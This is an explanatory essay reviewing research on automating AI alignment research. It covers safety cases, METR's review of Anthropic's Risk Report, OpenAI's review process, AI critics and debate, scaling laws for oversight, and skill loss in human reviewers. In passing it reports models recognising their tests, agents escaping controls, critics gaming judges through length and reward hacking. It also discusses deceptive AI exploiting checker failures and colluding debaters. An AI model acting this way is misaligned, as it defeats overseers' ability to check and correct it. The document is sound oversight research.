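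An engineer who verifies physical AI systems thought the paper overstated how much of the problem is hard. Engineers in that field measure which relevant situations their tests have covered and keep looking for kinds of situation they had overlooked. This makes part of a vague judgement measurable, although it doesn't help with correlated evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment. The engineer expected most of the remaining difficulty to arise where a model behaves differently because it is being measured. That is still a large exception, given how often Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised its tests.

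Another commenter doubted that better methods of combining evidence would be enough. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of mortgages with sound mathematics, but they had estimated the correlation between defaults using data from years when house prices only rose. Each model was reasonable within that framing, and nobody involved had an incentive to question it. The example supports the paper's conclusion but makes its remedy look harder, because reviewers would have to notice a mistake in how everyone had framed the problem.

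### What testing leaves to people

A 2024 forum post, *Automation collapse*, argues that letting agents design safety methods and accepting whichever ones pass good experiments saves less human work than it appears to. Suppose an agent searches through thousands of training methods, and people approve one because the resulting models behave well in tests. They still have to supply a reason to believe that those tests would have exposed an unsafe model, and that reason has to cover the agent, its environment and the tests together.

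They would need the same kind of argument for a method they had designed themselves, with AI filling in the details. The automated scheme therefore amounts to a human-designed one and deserves the same scrutiny. The post recommends writing the safety case before the automated work starts, since the same agents might also speed up development of riskier models.

People can avoid the collapse by judging the agent's methods and reasoning as well as its results, but this depends much more on their ability to check. The alternative is to trust the AI to know when it is right, which is the handover that Carlsmith describes. A commenter pointed out that reading the AI's arguments doesn't completely remove the problem, because people still need reason to think that an argument they find convincing is correct.

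The post accepts that automation might still allow much faster progress under a collapsed scheme. One safety argument could cover thousands of experiments, as the scores did in Anthropic's alignment studies. Someone would have to redo the argument only when a more capable model undermines it. If people instead read the agents' reasoning, their work grows with the amount the agents write.

Tests can also make a safe model look dangerous. An agent might search through many rewordings of a harmless request until it finds one that makes a well-behaved model misbehave. The weakness would be real, but it would be poor evidence that the model has bad intentions. To decide whether such a result counts, reviewers would need to understand in detail how the agent found it. The ten-test example assumed that an aligned model always passes, but in practice reviewers would also have to spend time on false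 alarms.

### Anthropic's February Risk Report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that claim. The question was easier than whether a model has hidden goals, because it concerned only what the models could do.

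Even so, Anthropic had few good measurements left. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Bowkis and colleagues cite this survey as an example of how people may already be forming overall assessments without setting them out formally.

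METR thought that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 49% and at practically zero would have given the same answer. Staff could also read in the survey's title and introduction that it would help Anthropic rule a dangerous capability in or out, and the key table's heading described the abilities listed as ones "we don't expect to see".

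Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. One never directly answered the question. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges and noted that Anthropic hadn't followed up with anyone whose answer implied a low risk.

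The survey has the ten-test problem, because its 16 answers shared a questionnaire, an employer and a strong hint about the expected result. Surveying 160 employees in the same way would have made the result look firmer without removing this main weakness. METR's advice to reword the survey therefore seems more important than its advice to enlarge it.

METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, which METR found plausible but thought needed an explicit argument. METR hadn't examined this closely because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons. Anthropic had also assumed that ruling out full automation was enough, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction. METR's October assessment suggests that this gap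 mattered in practice, because Anthropic's progress had sped up while people still supervised the work.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but it also had its own tests of the model, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. Some of the most reassuring evidence therefore came from releasing the model. Such evidence can help reviewers assess a model after its release, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release a model that might be harmful.

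### How long the review took

METR had unusually good access. For an earlier review, Anthropic had given it an internal critique, a version of that report containing five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For this one, Anthropic added another internal review, the survey questions, and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. Anthropic was also allowed to veto publication and remove sensitive information, but did neither. METR wants future reviews to have no such veto.

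The review officially began on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the final versions on 27 April. METR published its findings on 8 May, nine weeks after starting. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the Risk Report nor the review covered.

Much of that time probably went on waiting for replies and clearing the text for publication, so it doesn't measure how quickly experts can judge a report. METR (2026) had been faster in reviewing Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. That report was dated 11 February, and METR published its review on 12 March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models, but only for one month ending on 16 March.

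Companies' own reports also go out of date. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

### Safety cases before training continues

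A developer could avoid relying on late reviews by waiting for the assessment to finish before taking its next step. OpenAI proposed something close to this in September, after agents had escaped its controls several times. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, a practice that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

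*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the most detailed account of the review process. The team responsible for a training run writes the safety case, which covers alignment training, the isolation of the model and live monitoring. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent report, to which the team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to be ready to pause every affected run.

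The dissent report is the best part of this design, because it makes finding errors somebody's job. It also gives senior leaders, who may have little time, less to read. But if they all rely on the same two documents, their vetoes aren't independent. Suppose each of three leaders would spot a bad safety case half the time. One bad case in eight would get through if they judged independently, compared with one in two if they all missed the same cases.

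The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it was released to the public. The report added that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight by a board committee, so the group's review doesn't seem to be automatic.

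### Who would check them, and how fast

Very few people have experience of writing or judging safety cases for AI. OpenAI lost one of them in October when it dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company's safety staff depend on close collaboration with outside experts and that the dismissals would discourage it. OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). On 9 October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. A programme that depends on so few specialists can't quickly take on more cases.

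The first runs under the new approach also moved faster than the outside checks. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, three days after publishing the proposal, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three days would be very little time to write and review a safety case, although staff may have done much of the work during the pause. On 22 October, three weeks into training, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

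David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, said in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one former employee's account, but few people have been better placed to see how much time these reports get.

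OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. If a developer finishes a new model every month and an outside review takes nine weeks, two newer models will exist by the time each review appears. Three review teams could cover every model, but each review would still take nine weeks. The developer has to wait for the review or go ahead without it.

In the simple model of research speed, safety research kept up with capabilities research once capabilities researchers spent more than 18% of their old working time waiting for computing power. Waiting for a safety case would have the same effect. Scarce checkers would then slow both fields, and safety tools would have time to catch up with the models. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases but hasn't given a figure, so nobody outside can tell how close the delay comes to that threshold.

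A developer that waits alone may fall behind its competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards under which every company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. They leave open who would enforce the rule. They would set the levels mainly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. Outside checkers would therefore have to confirm that a model had reached the threshold before they could start on its safety case.

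## AI systems as checkers of AI work

A developer that can't wait nine weeks for an outside review could have AI systems do the checking instead. AI checkers work as fast as the agents they check, and a developer can run as many copies as its computing power allows. In the simple model of research speed, people did all the checking, which made up 20% of safety work. If AI did nearly all the checking, safety research would speed up about as much as everything else. This is the main reply to the claim that human checking capacity limits safety research, and it holds only if people have good reason to believe the AI checkers' verdicts.

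### Judging the work and judging its author

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by working through its claims or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. In practice people do both at once. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but those qualities are good evidence only because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be very weak evidence.

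Reviewers of human research can usually assume that the researcher was trying to do good work, so they look mainly for honest mistakes. Reviewers have less reason to assume this about an AI agent, which may have learned in training to please its reviewers. They need either a stronger check on the agent's output or better evidence about the agent itself.

Most methods of scalable oversight strengthen the check on an AI system's output. Some of those on Carlsmith's list mainly extend human judgement to more work. For example, a developer can train an AI system to imitate expert reviewers, or pay for a few very careful evaluations and train a cheaper system to reproduce the verdicts. Such a system will tend to copy the reviewers' mistakes as well as their skill. AI-written critiques, debate and breaking tasks into parts are more ambitious because they are meant to improve the judgement itself.

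### AI-written critiques

An AI critic reads a piece of work and lists possible flaws, and a person decides whether each one is real. This helps if a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Saunders and colleagues tested the method on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who saw the model's critiques found more flaws at every level of severity than people who worked alone, with the largest increase in minor flaws. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used.

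The help made the reviewers' checks better, but they took about as long as before, or slightly longer because they had more flaws to write up. In the model of research speed, safety checking had to become at least five times faster for safety research to keep pace with capabilities research, and nothing in this experiment suggests such a speedup. Saunders and colleagues had also trained the critic on data from the same group of people, so it mostly helped them be more careful at a task they could already do.

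In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on work that was harder for the judge. A strong model answered a problem and argued for its answer. A second copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the same judge also decided without hearing the critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles with known solutions. Elasky and colleagues gave equal weight to the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, so the judge could not score well by approving everything.

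| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

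The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It helped mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the work much less often once the critic had commented, relying on its opinion instead. A tired human reviewer could easily do the same, which would leave the decision to the AI critic.

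A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so the method can take little compute. Elasky and colleagues suggest that before using a critic, a developer should test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this rule. The test also requires known answers, so it gives little evidence of whether a critic would help with a safety case.

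### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two AI systems can read each other's arguments and point out errors before a less capable judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent was looking for its weak points. The judge would then only have to settle the point in dispute.

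Early results were modest. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones. Judges did better with a debate than with a single "consultant" that argued for one answer and replied to the judge's questions. But the consultant was a weak baseline because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and debate was not clearly better than having the judge answer alone.

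The comparison with a consultant still matters because most people who use AI are in the position of the consultant's judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in this position, and many human judges in earlier experiments erred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A scientist who reads one agent's report likewise has no opponent to point out what it omits.

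The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

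Debate therefore helped people change their minds in the right direction, but their final accuracy was only 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with so few people 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is still far below what anyone would want before accepting a safety argument.

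Replacing the human judges with AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop may be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected themselves. The opposite happened in more varied panels. Adding judges who think alike could therefore make a panel worse.

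Debate may be more useful for training models than for settling individual questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve hard maths problems. A copy of the model argued that each solution was wrong, and a weaker Gemini model judged the exchange. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in this training. For comparison, they also trained the model without a critic, and then using the right answers, to estimate the best achievable result.

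The model reached 74.7% accuracy with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the right answers. Debate's gain of two points is small, but its effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, the model kept learning to persuade the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic, its accuracy stayed near its peak. This helps a developer who lacks the right answers and so can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

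The critic also learned to cheat. In early runs it won almost every exchange by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think such cheating is probably the default unless developers restrict the players. The limit also prevents full explanations, which may be acceptable for a maths problem, but a flaw in a safety case may take much more than 150 words to explain.

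### Breaking the work into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a whole piece of research may be able to judge its parts. In one early proposal, iterated amplification, people with AI help answer a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. The method saves little time if people have to check every part, so some researchers have recently studied how few parts they need to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that the number can be very small. Suppose Alice, an AI system, claims that a long calculation gives a certain result. She writes out the result of every step. Bob, a second AI system, either accepts the calculation or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and its inputs. If the step is wrong, Alice loses, and if it is right, Bob does. For a calculation with m steps, the judge needs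 to read at most

log₂(m) + 3

bits of the record, most of them to find the step Bob has named. A million steps take about 23 bits and a billion about 33. The agents can do a thousand times more work and the judge reads ten more bits.

If people could check research this way, Amdahl's law would hardly limit how much AI could speed it up. But the proof makes the strong assumptions that Bob finds an error whenever one exists, that every step follows a fixed rule, and that the judge never misapplies the rule. Much research code might come close to meeting these assumptions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a looser version, in which models that disagree work together to reduce their dispute to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

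Many steps in a safety argument follow no fixed rule. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to the next real model. An error here could invalidate the whole assessment, and experts may disagree about the answer. Splitting the work into parts still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far that is true of alignment research.

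### From checking the work to trusting its author

Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could evaluate new string theory, no matter how finely the task was divided or how many debates they read. Physicists might be equally unable to evaluate superhuman string theory from AI systems. When people can't judge the output even with help, they have to rely on evidence about how it was produced.

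Some evidence for trusting a model's unchecked work comes from studying how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some reason to trust it at level 3. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of what it is trying to do, and even ruling out certain kinds of deception would make its unchecked work more credible. Carlsmith considers it especially important to detect a model that deliberately misleads its examiners, because it could spoil the behavioural evidence.

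If the evidence about the process were strong enough, people could hand over the research. Carlsmith stresses that developers don't have to do this as soon as AI matches the best human researchers, because people could go on supervising even a superhuman system. Bowkis and colleagues cite Joshua Clymer's 2025 post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* as an inspiration for their plan, in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. Under this plan, the developer hands over the main responsibility once agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task.

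If a new agent will also do safety research, its assessors must check whether it is scheming and estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess its successor.

Early success may make people careless when they most need to be cautious. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research to near-human AI might seem fine at first but leave little margin if things suddenly went wrong. Its author had proposed giving safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them, to see whether they would notice, but now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work in that form.

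### How far a chain of checkers can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an adversary. They rated the players on the Elo scale that chess uses, where the chance that the overseer wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

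An overseer whose rating is 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, as a rough measure of general ability. The table gives their estimates for an adversary 400 points ahead on the Arena scale, assuming the overseer makes the best possible use of intermediate models.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
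|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. None of these overseers would be reliable enough to trust with a powerful system. However, the games are simple, the models are now old, and Engels and colleagues only instructed the adversaries to misbehave. The hidden flaws were also often obvious to people. The more useful finding is that the balance between overseer and adversary differed from game to game. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. Developers may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight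 that favour the overseer.

They also modelled a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the final system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and that a point of general ability is worth a point in the game to either player. Their formula then gives these chances that the whole chain succeeds:

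| Number of steps | Game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage | Game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, splitting one hopeless match into two steps gives two even matches. Four shorter steps do a little better, but with more than four, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier matches. Without an advantage, using a chain of steps lowers the chance of success. An advantage of 800 points would raise the best result to about 88%. So the choice of oversight method matters more than the number of steps. A small gap between generations, which the plan of Bowkis and colleagues relies on, is not enough by itself.

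### Who checks the checker?

Lermen objects that using AI to check AI work requires an aligned checker, which alignment research has not yet produced. Developers would also need to confirm that the checker is aligned before relying on it. If alignment research is harder to automate than capabilities research, a trustworthy checker may arrive too late to help.

Debate is a partial solution to the problem of untrustworthy AI checkers, because it doesn't need trustworthy debaters. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge trusts neither side and relies on each one's incentive to expose the other. This fails if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues mention and set aside. A developer could also use an older model as the checker, since people have had more time to study it and so have better grounds for trusting it. But an older model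 is usually weaker, and weaker judges are easier to fool. Kenton and colleagues imitated this arrangement in a training experiment by using a smaller, weaker model as the judge. When they weakened the judge further, the solver learned to exploit it sooner, though an extra round of debate made up for this.

An AI checker may also have the same blind spots as the agent whose work it checks. Suppose 10% of the agent's results contain a serious error and the checker catches 80% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, 2% of results contain an error that gets through, and a second independent checker cuts this to 0.4%. If half the errors lie in a blind spot that the agent and checkers share, and each checker catches 80% of the rest, the share is 6%, and a second checker cuts it only to 5.2%.

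AI judges do tend to be wrong together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax models, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean identical ones. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that a jury of n is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

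When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.95, a hundred judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones, and at 0.7 they are equivalent to about 1.4. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have. These figures describe errors that judges share with one another, not how often a checker misses the mistakes of the model whose work it checks. But if both models were built from similar data by similar methods, the checker could easily miss those mistakes too.

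Human reviewers also share biases, so the fair comparison is between a mixed group of human and AI checkers and a purely human one. Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught some bugs that very good engineers missed, which suggests that people and AI systems make somewhat different mistakes and that a mixed group would catch more.

### Why correlated evidence resists the usual remedies

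Better checks on individual results would not be enough to determine whether a whole model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for tasks that people are bad at judging, but think neither yet solves the problem of combining correlated evidence.

A developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope the skill generalises. But if the tests measure honesty poorly, the agent learns to predict a poor measure. To find out whether the skill had generalised, people would have to judge the agent's experiments, which they couldn't do reliably in the first place. They could avoid this only with a much better theory of how models generalise.

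The other is scalable oversight, which has trouble combining judgments about the parts of an assessment into a judgment about the whole. A debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so settling the disputed step settles the claim. An overall safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the earlier example of ten tests with a possible shared flaw, people could judge each test result correctly and still conclude that the risk was 1.5 in a million when it was 2.4%. A critic would find no misjudged result to dispute. The critic could still attack the assumption that the tests are independent, but the judge would then need a good estimate of how likely the shared flaw is.

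Bowkis and colleagues suggest several projects in response. An agent could distil a large body of research into a few new experiments, scored by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from those experiments alone. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to look for. Researchers could also have agents forecast sets of related events, where the outcomes show whether an agent combined its evidence properly. They could also test whether oversight methods help non-experts judge work that experts can already judge. The paper reports no results from these projects.

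Carlsmith is more hopeful and sees "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. One reason is that checkers only have to recognise work at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging a superintelligence. He also thinks AI agents could first automate experimental safety research, which people evaluate fairly well, and then run large numbers of experiments to improve the checking of other research. For instance, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which oversight methods help people find them.

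This is a strong reply to the worry that nobody can tell whether an AI checker works. It is weaker for conceptual research, where right answers are scarce, as Carlsmith admits. He suggests using narrower philosophical questions on which experts agree, or asking models to forecast events that happened after their training data ends. If the forecast events were related, the same experiment would also test whether a checker can combine correlated evidence. Someone would still have to decide whether a checker that forecasts well is likely to judge a model's safety well, and that decision would be hard to check.

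## Measures to keep human understanding in step with AI output

Developers who rely on AI checkers still need people who can tell when the checkers are wrong, and those people can lose that skill if AI does the work that kept them in practice. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation may narrow this gap, because researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it and AI agents leave far more detailed records of their work than people do. It may also widen the gap if companies employ fewer researchers, or if the remaining ones lose the hands-on knowledge they need to notice errors. A company may also leave some of its reviewers' capacity unused to save time or money.

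### Learning less with AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 software developers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. The developers had 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a Python library new to most of them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could read the code, find bugs in it and explain the library's concepts. People need these skills to supervise AI-written code.

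Developers with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The developers with the assistant weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without it learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

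Some people used the assistant and still learned a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people asked about concepts or made sure they understood the code they received, and the groups' average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left most of the writing or debugging to the assistant, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. The groups averaged only about four people each. People also chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

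The experiment measured how people learn something new in a single session, so it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, whereas agents now complete whole tasks while the researcher does something else. Working with agents probably leaves even fewer chances to learn, but this study doesn't show how large that effect is.

### Better checkers, weaker reviewers

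Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how an organisation could lose checking skill through sensible decisions. The organisation has an automated checker and human reviewers whose skill declines unless it pays for practice and training. Once the checker catches nearly all errors, extra human skill catches few more, so the organisation pays for less of it. If the checker then breaks down, or the work changes so that the checker no longer detects the errors in it, the less skilled reviewers have to find those errors themselves.

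In a numerical example, Gan and Gan compare three organisations that are identical except for the quality of their checkers:

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

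These figures come from assumed costs, not measurements. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error, so they are not careless. Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%, so the better checker is worth having for most work.

If an AI system used in safety research is trying to deceive its overseers, it could wait for the checker to fail, when 78.5% of errors get past the reviewers at the best-equipped organisation. An average over periods when the checker works and periods when it fails would hide this weakness.

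The result depends on automated checking being a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and improving them might encourage organisations to keep more experts. In the model, automated checking and human skill are substitutes if reviewers wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound work. Below that rate, a better checker still reduces investment in skill if it can catch at least half of the errors without expert help.

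Retraining people after the checker fails would come too late. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required skill level until then, the organisation needs about 1.37 times that level when the failure begins. If a period is three months and a new reviewer takes two years to train, the organisation needs about 2.1 times the required level.

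An organisation can measure its reviewers' skill by planting known errors in work it has already verified. In AI research, these might include a wrong sign, an unsuitable statistical test or test data that has leaked into the training data. Gan and Gan use a standard score from the theory of signal detection:

score = z(share of planted errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound work scores 1.64. Catching 90% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate scores 2.93, and flagging work at random scores zero.

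A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is large enough to tell those two reviewers apart but too small to detect a slight decline from one period to the next. If each case were a whole paper, reviewing all 200 would take 2,400 hours at Leike's estimate of 12 hours per paper, so a laboratory would have to use much shorter cases. The test also measures only how well reviewers find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

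Maintaining skill costs money that a competitor might not spend. In the example, ensuring that reviewers could always catch at least half the errors unaided adds nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers, but about 15% with the best one. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors also lets skill fall much further. With the middle checker, its reviewers catch 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%. AI developers wouldn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe either, so they have a similar reason to underinvest in skill.

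### What medicine and aviation show

The closest real-world evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. In a study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so it can't show whether the doctors lost skill, made less effort or saw different patients.

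Airline pilots also appear to lose skill without practice. In simulator tests of 126 pilots, recent flying predicted manual landing skill better than total experience did. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government inspectors found that the regulator wasn't well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Gan and Gan say that none of this evidence establishes how a change in practice affects people's later ability to check work unaided, or how long it takes to restore the skill. It comes from ordinary automation, so it is even weaker evidence about people who check AI research. Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing how well each team works without it. An AI company could run such a study on its own staff.

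Some regulators require practice without waiting for a study. To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Laboratories could set a minimum amount of unaided checking and test reviewers regularly, although staff would work more slowly when checking unaided.

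### Comprehension audits

Practice helps people keep their ability to check research, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood a particular result. Bodkin and colleagues, who found reviewers' comments thinning out in open-source AI projects, propose testing this directly with a comprehension audit. Outside auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it.

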